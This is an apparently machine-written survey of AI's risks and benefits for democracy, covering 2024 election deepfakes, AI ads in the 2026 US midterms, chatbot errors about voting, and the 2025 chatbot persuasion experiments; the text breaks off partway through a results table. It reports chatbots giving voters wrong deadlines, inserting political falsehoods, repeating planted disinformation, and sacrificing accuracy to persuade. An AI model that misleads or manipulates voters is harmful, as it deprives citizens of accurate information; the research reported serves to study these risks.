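# Long-term risks of AI to democratic states, and the public debate over threats and benefits

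## What a democratic state depends on, and how AI could harm or help it

In a democracy, political power belongs to the people, who in most modern states exercise it by voting for representatives. Artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that builds systems for tasks that otherwise take human thought, matters to democracy because politics depends on language and organised human work. Candidates make speeches, legislators draft bills, citizens argue, and clerks, police officers and judges carry out the resulting decisions. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from vast amounts of text to write, answer questions and converse, and they can now do some of each of these jobs.

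Scholars, journalists and politicians disagree about how AI will affect democracy. Many fear that it could weaken or end democratic government, if not at the next election then over years or decades. Others expect it to inform voters, help them find agreement and make governments more responsive. The dispute is about whether AI could undermine democratic government over the long run, and whether the debate, which seems to lean towards the dangers, gives enough weight to the benefits. *Consequences of a skewed discourse around generative AI and elections* (Simon and Altay, 2025) criticises the debate about elections for this imbalance.

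### What keeps rulers answerable

In a democratic state, citizens choose and remove their rulers in free elections, and law, courts and a free press bind those rulers between elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), from the Varieties of Democracy project (V-Dem) at the University of Gothenburg, lists the conditions that democratic elections must meet. They must be free, fair and recurring, all adults must have the vote, parties must be able to form and compete on a reasonably level field, and the winners must really govern. A liberal democracy also has a legislature and courts that can check the executive, and a rule of law that protects everyone's liberties equally.

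All of this depends on people to enforce it. A president who defies a court or cancels an election still needs soldiers to hold the streets, officials to process the orders, workers to keep the economy going and taxpayers to fund the government. Any of these groups can refuse. Autocracies depend on the same groups, and many last for decades, so this dependence doesn't guarantee democracy, but it does limit what a ruler can do against a population that objects. Some writers think AI could remove this limit. *Democracy isn’t ready for the AI revolution*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the deepest threat comes from governments and elites gaining power while needing everyone else less. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) argues more broadly that modern democracy rests on an unusual set of conditions that may not last.

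### A decline that began before generative AI

Democracy was already in decline when chatbots arrived. Nord and colleagues counted 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. About 74 percent of the world's people, some 6 billion, lived in the autocracies, and only 7 percent lived in liberal democracies. V-Dem classes 44 countries as "autocratizing", meaning that their democratic quality is falling substantially, up from 12 in 2005. Only 18 were becoming more democratic. The autocratizing countries include autocracies that are becoming harsher and democracies that are backsliding, where people who already hold office weaken elections, courts, media or other checks.

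These counts are uncertain because V-Dem relies on the judgement of scholars and country experts, and 21 countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. The size of the decline also depends on whether one averages across countries or people. On V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1, the average across countries has fallen 10 percent since its peak in 2012. The average weighted by population has fallen 30 percent since its peak in 2003, because several very populous countries, including India and the United States, have declined.

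The number of liberal democracies peaked at 45 in 2009 and has since fallen to 31, while the number of democracies of all kinds peaked at 95 in 2016. Both declines began before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, so generative AI, the kind that produces text, images, sound or video, did not start them. Governments have mostly used older tools. Among the 44 autocratizing countries, Nord and colleagues found media censorship in 32 and repression of civil society in 30. AI could still have sped up the decline later, but anyone who blames it for a bad year has to show a change from the existing downward trend.

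The United States shows why elections alone are a poor gauge of democracy. In 2025, V-Dem did not classify it as a liberal democracy, for the first time in over 50 years. Its score for the legislature's power to constrain the executive fell by a third that year, while its scores for elections held steady. Looking for AI's effects only in vote counts would miss this kind of damage.

### Three levels of effect

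*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, 2024) is a broader review by 23 authors from universities, AI companies and civic organisations. It sorts the effects of AI into epistemic, material and foundational ones, and describes both dangers and opportunities at each level.

Epistemic effects concern what citizens know and how they reason about it. The best-known threat is the deepfake, an image, recording or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. Besides deceiving people, deepfakes can cause a less obvious harm, which Summerfield and colleagues describe. News organisations have long settled disputes by publishing recordings, but once the public knows that any recording may be fake, a politician embarrassed by a genuine one can dismiss it. Researchers call this the "liar's dividend", and teaching people about deepfakes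 can increase it. AI may also make political conversations more civil. One experiment paired American voters who disagreed about gun control and had a language model suggest politer wordings for their messages. They accepted the suggestions about two thirds of the time, and when they did, participants found the conversation better and showed more respect for an opponent's right to disagree, though they may or may not have become better informed.

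Automated fact-checking could also help at this level, but its early results were weaker. When researchers asked ChatGPT to classify more than 20,000 news items that human checkers had already rated, it agreed with the humans about 70 percent of the time. It did equally well on events after its training had ended, so it was evidently judging by plausibility. Newer systems can look things up, but better checking does not ensure that people heed the results. A separate study found that people were as likely to believe and share items that ChatGPT had marked false as items it had marked true.

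AI's material effects are its effects on how elections and government operate. Summerfield and colleagues report that American activists use a tool called EagleAI to challenge voter registrations in bulk, often on thin evidence. Because the software makes each challenge easy to prepare, a group can file a large number just before the review deadline and leave officials no time to reject the bad ones. AI could also save citizens effort. A chatbot that explains government web pages, such as one the UK has launched, can help people find out what they are entitled to or when they can vote, if its answers are right. In one test of the models then available, more than half of the answers to practical questions about voting in the US were inaccurate.

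Foundational effects are those on the principles of democracy and the balance of power that supports them. The threat most directly connected to elections is the loss of accountability. Voters can punish a minister for a bad decision, but if an AI system was involved, nobody may be able to tell whether the minister or the system made it. An airline has already argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own mistakes. AI could also give citizens a wider role. Language models can already summarise the opinions of small groups in a balanced way, and Summerfield and colleagues suggest that newer models could do this for thousands of people at once, which would give governments a new way to learn what the public wants between elections.

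The evidence gets weaker from one level to the next. Researchers can assign voters at random to a chatbot and measure the effect, and election offices can count challenged registrations. Nobody can run a controlled trial on whether a state drifts towards authoritarian rule, so foundational claims, both hopeful and fearful, rely on history and on reasoning about incentives. Summerfield and colleagues recommend "neither exuberant optimism nor despairing pessimism", which is sensible but leaves open how much weight each side deserves.

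### Near-term harms and lasting changes

AI has already been used to try to mislead voters and lower turnout. A fake video in which a former rival seemed to endorse one of the candidates appeared on the day of Taiwan's 2024 election and drew hundreds of thousands of views. The same year, an automated phone call in a synthetic version of President Joe Biden's voice urged people in New Hampshire not to vote in the state's primary. Analysts at CETaS, a research centre at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, found further attempts to use AI to lower turnout in elections during 2025.

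Harms like these happen at a particular time, to a particular target, and can often be remedied. Officials can debunk the video, prosecutors can pursue the caller, and voters get another chance at the next election. A long-term harm is a lasting change in who holds power, or in whether anyone can take it away from them, and the next election does not correct it. Summerfield and colleagues found little evidence that the 2024 fakes changed any result, but that finding covers only the near term. Near-term harms can also contribute to long-term ones. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, expects little effect on election results in the near future and worries instead about a steady erosion of trust in institutions, which many small deceptions could add to even if none of them decided a vote.

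Dean Jackson, a researcher on technology and democracy, and Samuel Woolley, who studies disinformation at the University of Pittsburgh, want attention to shift to these long-term risks. *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy* (2025; published in Spanish as *Los peligros reales de la IA para la democracia*, 2026) names three: that AI will replace political communication, that it will concentrate wealth and power until only the façade of democracy remains, and that it will starve the sources of trustworthy information. Jackson and Woolley think these dangers are years or decades away and would arise only if governments adopt AI with little regulation or thought.

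Democratic representatives need to know what people want, but some of the ways they find out are already unreliable. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on repealing its "net neutrality" rules in 2017, it received 22 million. About a third came from automated accounts set up by telecommunications companies, and another third came from a single computer science student. Jackson and Woolley expect AI to make such flooding easier. They also expect pollsters who lack willing respondents to use AI to guess what the missing voters would have said. Their deeper objection is that even a perfect poll would lack deliberation, in which citizens exchange reasons before they decide. When researchers brought 500 American voters together to discuss divisive policies, the participants' views moved closer together and their hostility to the other party fell. Jackson and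 Woolley infer that legislators who rely on data instead of discussion will become more rigid, but this is a guess, since the experiment did not involve legislators.

Some see AI agents that vote on behalf of the people a decision affects as a benefit to democracy, while others see them as a threat. Summerfield and colleagues mention that researchers have piloted this approach in allocating food, though they call its use for high-stakes decisions controversial. For Jackson and Woolley, replacing public reasoning with computation would be undemocratic however accurate the computation was. The disagreement depends on what democracy is for. If its purpose is to give people the policies they prefer, a faithful AI proxy could improve on a low-turnout election. If its value lies in people reasoning with one another and accepting a result they helped to make, a proxy would remove that participation.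 *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, an article on citizen-initiated referendums, draws a similar contrast for direct democracy, where AI makes proposals cheap to draft and promote. It describes one future of frequent "automated plebiscites" with little discussion, and another in which AI supports discussion.

Jackson and Woolley argue that the owners of capital have tolerated democracy, and its demands for redistribution, partly because they needed an educated workforce and partly because workers had the bargaining power to keep up the pressure. If AI can do the work, owners need educated workers less, and workers lose bargaining power. They also cite research that finds inequality to be a strong predictor of democratic decline, even in old democracies. The argument is weakest in assuming that AI will raise inequality, since Summerfield and colleagues cite early studies in which language models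 helped less skilled workers most. But those studies measured people who used AI in their jobs, so they provide little evidence about what happens when firms no longer need those workers.

The remaining risk is to news. Chatbots and AI summaries answer questions with material that news organisations gathered, so readers have less reason to visit or subscribe, and there is less money for reporting. A few companies also gain control over what people learn. Social media companies already had such influence, but they mostly chose which human posts to show, whereas a chatbot writes the answer itself. Jackson and Woolley cite DeepSeek, a Chinese model that would not answer questions about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which for a time inserted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. However, Summerfield and colleagues note that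 the main chatbots of 2024 generally gave balanced answers to political questions, and could show users a wider range of views than social media do. That balance lasts only as long as the companies, or the governments that can pressure them, want it.

Jackson and Woolley also describe AI as a technology of uncertain usefulness. That judgement now looks dated because AI has advanced quickly, but this does not weaken their argument, since more capable AI is a better substitute for workers, reporters and officials.

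Matthew Botvinick, one of Summerfield's co-authors, reaches a grave conclusion by a somewhat different argument. He is a neuroscientist and AI researcher who holds a fellowship at Yale Law School and works at the AI company Anthropic. Botvinick (2026), in *AI and Political Freedom*, observes that people grew alarmed about democratic backsliding and about AI at the same time but seldom connected the two. He argues that leaders with authoritarian ambitions could use AI against institutions that are already weak. Mass unemployment could make voters receptive to authoritarian appeals, a security crisis could give a government the occasion to abuse emergency powers, and AI in intelligence work could be used to surveil political opponents. Jackson and Woolley also discuss job loss, but their concern is that citizens could lose their leverage over the powerful, whereas Botvinick's is that citizens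 could vote for a strongman. Jackson and Woolley call for slower adoption in government, audits, and policies on tax, labour and journalism, while Botvinick wants stronger institutions and, eventually, richer forms of citizen participation.

### Threat framing and benefit framing

Framing is the choice of which side of a subject to emphasize. Threat framing presents AI mainly as a danger to democracy, and benefit framing presents it mainly as a means of improving democracy. The philosopher Chris Bertram (2026) uses pure threat framing in *Into the darkness?*, writing that even if humanity survives AI, the technology may become "a means of endless tyranny". Beth Noveck, a professor at Northeastern University, uses benefit framing in her book *Reboot: AI and the Race to Save Democracy*. The book prompted a Brookings podcast episode, *How technology can help save democracy*, about using technology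 to engage citizens and rebuild trust.

The two framings differ in emphasis, so one person can hold both. In the Harvard Gazette interview *What if we used AI to strengthen democracy* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier, another of Summerfield's co-authors, grants that AI could serve surveillance, control and propaganda, but adds that people can also use it to resist all three. The economist Lionel Page, who is broadly optimistic about AI, describes two possible futures in *AI and democracy* (2026), one in which citizens use AI to check politicians' claims and one that resembles Orwell's *1984*. In *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) call the question of whether AI is good or bad for democracy too simplistic, and ask instead how to engage with AI and on whose terms.

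That is a fair point about design, but legislators and the public still have to divide their attention between threats and benefits, and there is a reason to give the threats more than half. A democracy that adopts a useful tool ten years late loses ten years of the benefit, while one that loses the ability to remove its rulers may not regain it. Summerfield and colleagues come close to making the counterargument that existing institutions may be unready for the changes AI brings, and that some of the benefits, such as better ways of hearing citizens, would help make them ready.

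## The 2024 election year: warnings about deepfakes and what happened

In 2024, more than 60 countries, with over half the world's population between them, held elections. It was the first big election year since the release of ChatGPT, and politicians, journalists and researchers had warned for months that deepfakes would disrupt it. Because so many countries voted in one year and several groups kept lists of the fakes, 2024 is an unusually good test of those warnings.

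### The forecasts

Two political scientists at Cornell University, Kreps and Kriner (2023), gave one of the fullest early warnings in *How AI Threatens Democracy*. They argued that generative AI endangers representation, accountability and trust, and called the possible consequences "immediate and severe". In their account, most people know little about policy, so legislators pay particular attention to citizens who feel strongly enough to write to them. If software can produce thousands of convincing letters, legislators can no longer judge public opinion from the letters they receive. A flood of machine-written text also makes it harder for voters to find out what officials have done. Voters might sensibly respond by believing nothing, and Kreps and Kriner expected those who still paid attention to rely on party loyalty.

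In January 2024 the World Economic Forum, in *These are the 3 biggest emerging risks the world is facing* (2024), ranked misinformation and disinformation (false information spread on purpose) as the most severe global risk of the next two years. It linked the danger to generative AI and to the nearly three billion people due to vote. The ranking reflected the fears of 1,490 surveyed experts from business, government, universities and civil society, according to IISD's *Misinformation, Polarization Among Top Short-term Risks*. The category covered all falsehoods, whether or not AI had produced them. "Adverse outcomes of AI technologies" was a separate entry, ranked 29th on the two-year list and sixth on the ten-year list.

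Other warnings were more dramatic. Věra Jourová, then a vice-president of the European Commission, likened AI disinformation to an "atomic bomb", and *Wired* ran the headline "Welcome to the AI Election Year", according to Randolf Carr and Paula Köhler in the Munich Security Conference's *AI-pocalypse Now?* (2024). CNBC Africa reported that the consultancy Eurasia Group put "ungoverned AI" among its top five risks for the year. In Michigan Public's *How AI deepfakes polluted elections in 2024*, Hany Farid, who studies manipulated media at the University of California, Berkeley, described the nightmare as a bombshell image or recording that appears within a day of the vote.

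People often confused Farid's prediction of a bombshell with Kreps and Kriner's prediction of declining trust. Researchers can find and count the traces a bombshell leaves, but trust could fall for years without any single incident that they would think to record.

### What researchers counted afterwards

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, reviewed all 78 cases of AI use in the 2024 elections that *Wired* had collected from around the world, and published the results in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* (Knight First Amendment Institute). They sorted the cases by intent, counting a video that showed a candidate saying something they had never said as deceptive, but not a parody, an openly AI-translated speech or a chatbot's mistake. Half of the cases, 39, involved no intent to deceive. Of the 22 cases in which candidates or supporters used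 AI to campaign, 19 seemed meant only to improve their material. One Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis typed his answers to voters and had a cloned voice read them out.

For each of the 39 deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan then estimated what a photo editor, video editor or voice actor would have charged for similar work. The estimates never exceeded a few hundred dollars. They conclude that AI did little to change political misinformation, because the hard part is getting a fake in front of people who will believe it, rather than making it. Those people mostly agree with its message already, so a crude edit is enough to convince them. During India's election, somebody cut the word "not" out of a clip of the opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he appeared to predict his rival's victory. Researchers call such edits "cheap fakes".

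The cost estimate is sound for a single fake, but it doesn't cover producing ten thousand different fakes or running a chatbot that argues with each voter separately. The large persuasion experiments of 2025 tested this use of chatbots.

The News Literacy Project, an American nonprofit that teaches people how to judge news, catalogued 941 false items of all kinds about the US election. AI played a part in only 6 percent, according to its *News literacy takeaways from the Misinformation Dashboard*. The most common tactic, with 147 examples, was to assert something without evidence. Six percent is about 56 items from a single country, which suggests that *Wired*'s worldwide list of 78 cases was far from complete. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that cases may be missing from it, and mention a similar list by the German Marshall Fund with 133 entries.

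CETaS, at the Alan Turing Institute, counted only items that had gone viral. Its researchers monitored three European votes in June and July 2024 and confirmed 16 cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election and 11 in the French and European Parliament elections combined, according to IET's *Researchers find no evidence that AI-generated content impacted recent European elections* (2024). An earlier CETaS study found AI interference in 19 of the 112 national elections since January 2023, TechInformed reported. The US presidential race produced far more viral AI items than the others, though the researchers still called the volume moderate, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*.

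Stockwell told a committee of the British parliament, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute*, that CETaS had found no conclusive evidence that misleading AI content meaningfully affected any 2024 election result. He said this was because such content was scarce compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and because the people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them.

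### What the counts can show about votes

To change a result, a fake has to reach voters who are still open to persuasion and change enough of their votes to overcome the margin. A list of viral fakes gives a rough idea of whether they reached such voters, but doesn't show whether they changed any votes or whether the race was close enough for those votes to matter. Carr and Köhler compared results with polls and saw no clear sign that AI had swung an election. But final polls are often wrong by a few points, so this comparison would miss a one-point shift, which is enough to decide a close race.

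The lists also include only the cases that somebody noticed. A deepfake of a president gets noticed, but machine-written comments or messages in private groups may not be. Zeve Sanderson of New York University told Michigan Public that researchers still lacked a rigorous picture of who used generative AI at scale and why. Local elections are another gap in the lists. Stockwell points out that voters in small contests may be less committed to a side, and that fewer fact-checkers and security officials are watching.

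Research on older influence campaigns gives some reason to expect small effects. CREST's *Disinformation*, a British review of lessons from the election year, reports that Americans' direct exposure to online influence operations was tiny and that persuasion may have small, short-lived effects on less prominent issues. Together with the counts, this is good evidence that no wave of visible fakes decided national elections, though it is weak evidence about any single close race.

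### New Hampshire, Slovakia, Romania and Ireland

The best-known fake of 2024 was meant to keep people from voting. Days before New Hampshire's Democratic primary, up to 25,000 voters received a call in which a synthetic version of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Lowering turnout is in one way easier than changing minds, since the caller needs no political argument. But Bruce Schneier and a co-author judged in *The Apocalypse That Wasn't* (Schneier on Security, 2024) that the call didn't seem to make much difference to the vote. Biden won easily, although his name wasn't on the ballot and supporters had to write it in. Kapoor and Narayanan add that a human impersonator could have recorded the same message.

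The man behind the call was a Democratic consultant who said he did it to warn people about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted him, but a jury acquitted him in 2025.

Slovakia's 2023 parliamentary election comes closer to the scenario Farid feared. A fake recording appeared to capture the leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia discussing with a journalist how to rig the vote, and days later the party suffered an upset defeat. Carr and Köhler call the recording's role uncertain. Many things can sway voters in the last days of a campaign, and the result alone doesn't show which ones did.

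Călin Georgescu, a far-right outsider whom most polls had placed well behind, won the first round of Romania's presidential election on 24 November 2024. The president then declassified intelligence reports about a coordinated TikTok campaign for Georgescu, and on 6 December, two days before the run-off, the Constitutional Court annulled the whole election. The court cited undeclared campaign money and the opaque use of digital technologies and artificial intelligence, which it said had manipulated voters and given one candidate an unfair advantage.

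The Romanian ruling refers to AI only vaguely. The judges did not identify a decisive deepfake or estimate how many votes AI had moved, and the intelligence reports dealt mainly with coordinated accounts and paid influencers, neither of which needs AI. The case is therefore poor evidence that deepfakes can steal an election, but it does suggest that fear of digital manipulation can help overturn one, even after more than nine million people have voted. Such a ruling may protect a democracy from a real attack, but a government that wanted to stay in power could also claim manipulation, so the amount of proof a court demands matters a great deal.

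In October 2025, in the last days of Ireland's presidential campaign, a fake bulletin in the style of RTÉ, the national broadcaster, showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing and announced that the vote was cancelled. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certificates, lists it among the main election fakes of that month. The video was the kind Farid had feared, because it appeared late, looked like real news, and gave anyone who believed it a reason not to vote. Connolly denounced it, Meta removed it from Facebook, and she won with about 63 percent of first-preference votes. Given that margin, the fake is very unlikely to have changed the winner. In a close race, the speed at which the correction spread would have mattered much more.

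### The American midterms of 2026

American campaigns spent almost nothing on AI-made advertising in 2024. For the November 2026 midterm elections, they spent at least $187 million promoting it, over 3,000 times as much, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The estimate comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists who track campaign advertising. The group had found 33 such ads by May, 164 by early September and 220 by 11 October. The final spending estimate covers nearly 300 ads, according to UA.News in *More than $187 million spent on AI political ads in the US*.

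The project's researchers find these ads by looking for AI disclaimers, following news reports and watching for AI visuals themselves, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). They then add up a tracking firm's estimates of what each ad cost to run. They are sure that they miss some ads, so the $187 million total is too low. The total also includes ads that use AI only to replace stock footage of, say, a handshake, so it does not measure spending on deepfakes.

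By 11 October, Republican candidates and groups accounted for 81 percent of the AI-made ads and 88 percent of the spending on them, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. After the election, NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) put the Republican share of spending at over 90 percent. Deck gives 90 percent as the share of ads, but the October figures make it more likely that this is the share of spending. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, thinks Republicans moved first because their leaders have championed AI and their voters were less likely to object.

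More than 70 percent of the videos in the October count had no disclosure that AI had helped make them. The real share is probably higher, because the researchers find some ads through their disclaimers and are more likely to miss unlabelled ones. Viewers can also miss a label. In one ad by Ken Paxton, the Republican candidate for the Senate in Texas, it stayed on screen for three seconds.

Some ads were obvious cartoons, such as one that hid a Democratic candidate from Michigan in a Trojan horse. But the Senate Republicans' campaign committee released a lifelike fake of Paxton's opponent, James Talarico, appearing to speak to the camera for more than a minute, as Dale describes in *Republicans release AI deepfake of James Talarico*. Kapoor and Narayanan's point about cost needs qualifying, because doctored photos and voice recordings were cheap before AI but polished television was not.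 One maker of campaign ads said a scene that used to cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000 to generate, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

Strategists from both parties told NHPR that the ads had not been memorable or decisive, and many of the candidates they supported lost. The ads may still have helped, since Republicans did badly across the country that November and some candidates might have lost by more without them. Paxton won his party's primary after an ad supporting him showed his rival, Senator John Cornyn, dancing with a Democratic congresswoman. He then lost to Talarico after several deepfakes of Talarico. Neither result shows how much the ads mattered. Campaigns did stop holding back on AI ads, and one Republican strategist expects that by 2028 viewers won't be able to tell an AI ad from a filmed one.

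Chatbots misled voters in 2026 without anyone intending it. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put real voters' questions to seven of them. In October, 13.9 percent of the answers about how, when and where to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9 percent could have led someone to miss a deadline, show up on the wrong day or skip a required step. On voting questions, Anthropic's Claude was wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten (NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, 2026). For a congressional district in Michigan, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

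Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active, because the researchers ran part of the test through the interface for software developers. The nonprofit said a separate comparison with the ordinary website had given similar results. Its scores are still better than those in the test that Summerfield and colleagues cited, in which more than half the answers were inaccurate, though the two tests used different questions. Results also depend on how a tester defines an error. The startup Forum AI found at least one factual error in almost 40 percent of election answers, according to AFP's *Spewing US election falsehoods, AI chatbots face scrutiny*, while the nonprofit found a clear factual error in 5.1 percent.

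Kapoor and Narayanan would class such mistakes as non-deceptive, which is right as far as intent goes. But a wrong deadline, like the New Hampshire call, can keep people from voting without changing their minds. Such errors also reach people one at a time, in reply to their own questions, so there is no viral clip for journalists to debunk. The test measured only the answers, and nobody knows how many voters acted on them. Many could have, since two in five Americans in one survey cited by AFP had used AI tools to look for election information.

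Chatbots also gave political operators a new way to reach voters. When asked which candidates in that same Michigan district cared about affordability, ChatGPT cited the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which looked like a local paper but had published only 16 stories, all about the Democratic candidate. The *Beacon* was one of 37 such sites, mostly promoting Democrats, that the digital security firm VisionHeight had identified as a network, according to NPR's *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (2026). Foreign operators can do the same. When researchers at the watchdog NewsGuard asked about a false claim of sexual misconduct against Talarico, which bore the marks of a Russian campaign, three AI tools from Google and Microsoft repeated it. AFP tested the tools again after fact-checkers widely debunked the story, and they cited the fact-checkers. Stockwell (2025),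 in *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots*, had already warned that attackers were planting material for chatbots to pick up.

### Slow damage to trust

Kreps and Kriner were writing about slower effects, so none of this settles whether they were right. In April 2024 Nick Clegg, a senior executive at Meta, remarked on how little anyone had used AI to disrupt elections. In June Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought it too soon to declare victory but said that Russian interference was aimed more at the Olympics than at the elections. A member of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about content, answered them in Just Security's *Don't Downplay Risks of AI for Democracy*. In 2004 the Pew Research Center had concluded that the internet was not harming democratic discussion, and in 2012 reports credited Facebook with raising turnout. Over the same years the internet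 was taking the advertising that paid for local newspapers, and many of them closed. This damage took years to show, and researchers studying online discussion were not looking at newspapers' finances.

This is a good reason to distrust early reassurances, but it doesn't show that AI is doing similar harm. Kapoor and Narayanan point to a different history, in which new tools for faking pictures or text have repeatedly caused alarm but little harm. In 1912, fear of retouched photographs led to a bill in the US Congress that would have made it a crime to edit a person's picture without consent. Either history could fit AI, so the answer has to depend on what has happened to trust since 2022.

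There is some direct evidence of damage. CETaS found voters in 2024 who could not tell whether the election material they saw was real. Politicians have also begun to benefit from the "liar's dividend" by dismissing real evidence as fake. PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* reports that Donald Trump called a crowd of Kamala Harris's supporters AI-generated, and that Mark Robinson, then North Carolina's lieutenant governor, blamed AI when CNN reported on his offensive posts. After the 2026 vote, NHPR reported that 61 percent of Americans were concerned that misleading deepfakes had affected it.

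That last figure measures worry, and people can worry about deepfakes they have never seen. Trust was also falling before generative AI existed, which Kapoor and Narayanan attribute to political polarisation and the collapse of newspaper revenue. Slow damage from AI is plausible, but nobody has measured it. To find AI's share of the decline, researchers would have to follow the same people over several years and test, among other things, whether they still believed genuine recordings.

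### Did the warnings prevent harm?

AI disinformation may have had little effect in 2024 because people had warned about it beforehand. Carr and Köhler list this first among their four reasons. The warnings led to new rules in the European Union and deepfake laws in several American states, and in February 2024 the big technology companies signed a pledge at the Munich conference to combat deceptive election content. OpenAI's systems rejected a quarter of a million requests for images of candidates. Many American campaigns avoided generative AI for fear of embarrassment.

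Schneier and his co-author judged OpenAI's ban on political uses ineffective and found such uses widespread. Carr and Köhler admit that the safeguards were piecemeal. Their other reasons, such as firm party loyalties and the immaturity of the technology, would have applied without any warnings. Older law also helped. An Indian AI artist told Michigan Public that deepfakes were rare in his country's election because everyone feared legal notices from angry candidates.

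By the 2026 midterms, American campaigns had become much less reluctant to use AI, and spending on AI ads had risen from under $50,000 to at least $187 million, yet strategists still saw little effect on voters. This suggests that caution in 2024 limited the number of AI ads, but that more of them would not have changed any election's result. The comparison is rough, because the tools and the candidates had also changed.

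Warnings can also do harm. In Britain's 2024 election, a rumour spread that one candidate did not exist because his profile picture looked AI-edited. He was real, but still received online abuse. Stockwell blames persistent exaggeration about AI for creating conditions in which such conspiracy theories thrive, and he asked the parliamentary committee to avoid speculation that could weaken confidence in election results.

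## Can chatbots change votes? The large experiments of 2025

Experiments can measure changes of opinion that lists of viral fakes can't show, because researchers decide who talks to a chatbot and who doesn't. In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* each published a large experiment. In both, a few minutes of conversation moved political opinions further than campaign advertising usually does. Neither study measured how many voters would have such a conversation outside a survey, and the effect on an election depends heavily on that number.

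### How a persuasion experiment works

Researchers usually recruit and pay participants through an online survey platform. Each person rates their agreement with a political statement, or their support for a candidate, on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assign people to groups. One group has a written conversation with a language model instructed to argue for one side. The control group chats about something nonpolitical or has no conversation. Everyone then gives a second rating.

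Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so any sizeable difference between their final ratings must come from the conversation. If the first group ends at 58 and the control group at 50, the persuasion effect is 8 points. Some teams contact the same people weeks or months later to see how much of the effect remains.

An effect of 8 points is an average shift, so it doesn't mean that 8 percent of people changed sides. Somebody who moves from 20 to 28 still opposes the policy. The participants also agreed to take part for a fee, while voters at home can close the chat.

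### What makes a chatbot persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 British adults for *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) and had each talk with one of 19 language models. The models argued for 707 policy positions, balanced between left and right. The conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid. Talking with GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, moved opinions 2.9 points more than reading a 200-word argument written by the same model. Between 36 and 42 percent of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

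The team then looked at why some chatbots persuaded better than others. Size helped a little, with a tenfold increase in computing power adding about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size, released seven months apart, differed by 3.5 points.

The researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one this model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to 9, which matched a much larger commercial model. A group that can't afford a leading model, or wants to avoid its safeguards, could use the same method.

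Tailoring the argument to the individual did much less, adding only 0.4 points. Similarly, none of the three earlier studies that Summerfield and colleagues reviewed found a significant gain from targeting. Many people have feared this kind of targeting since the company Cambridge Analytica used Facebook data in 2016.

Of the eight strategies, telling the model to provide facts and evidence worked best. It produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than facts. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further 0.3 points. The researchers assigned the strategies at random, so the advantage of the fact-heavy instruction is solid. The link to the number of claims is a correlation, so something else about those conversations could explain part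 of it.

Many of the chatbots' claims were inaccurate. Hackenburg's team checked 466,769 claims using an AI system with web search, whose ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. The system rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate, but accuracy fell from 78 to 62 percent for the newer version of GPT-4o when it was told to rely on information to persuade people. The team estimated that a chatbot with every persuasive feature switched on would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed. Under those conditions, about 30 percent of the claims were inaccurate.

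Falsehood itself didn't seem to persuade people. When the researchers told one model to make facts up, its accuracy fell slightly and its persuasiveness didn't rise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body where several of the researchers work, suggests an explanation in *How do AI models persuade?*: a model that has to produce many facts may run out of reliable ones and start using weaker material.

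### Voters before real elections

The *Nature* study, by Hause Lin and colleagues, tested chatbots' influence on voters' choices in upcoming elections. Two months before the 2024 presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump (Vargiu and Nai, 2025, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*). The model had instructions to stay respectful, keep to facts and fit its arguments to what the participant cared about. According to Nature Asia (2025), the participants knew that it would try to persuade them. The team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (AIhub, 2026) gives the results by country.

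| Country | Participants | Who moved | Shift in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | more than 2,300 | Likely Trump voters, towards Harris | 3.9 |
| United States | (same experiment) | Likely Harris voters, towards Trump | 1.5 |
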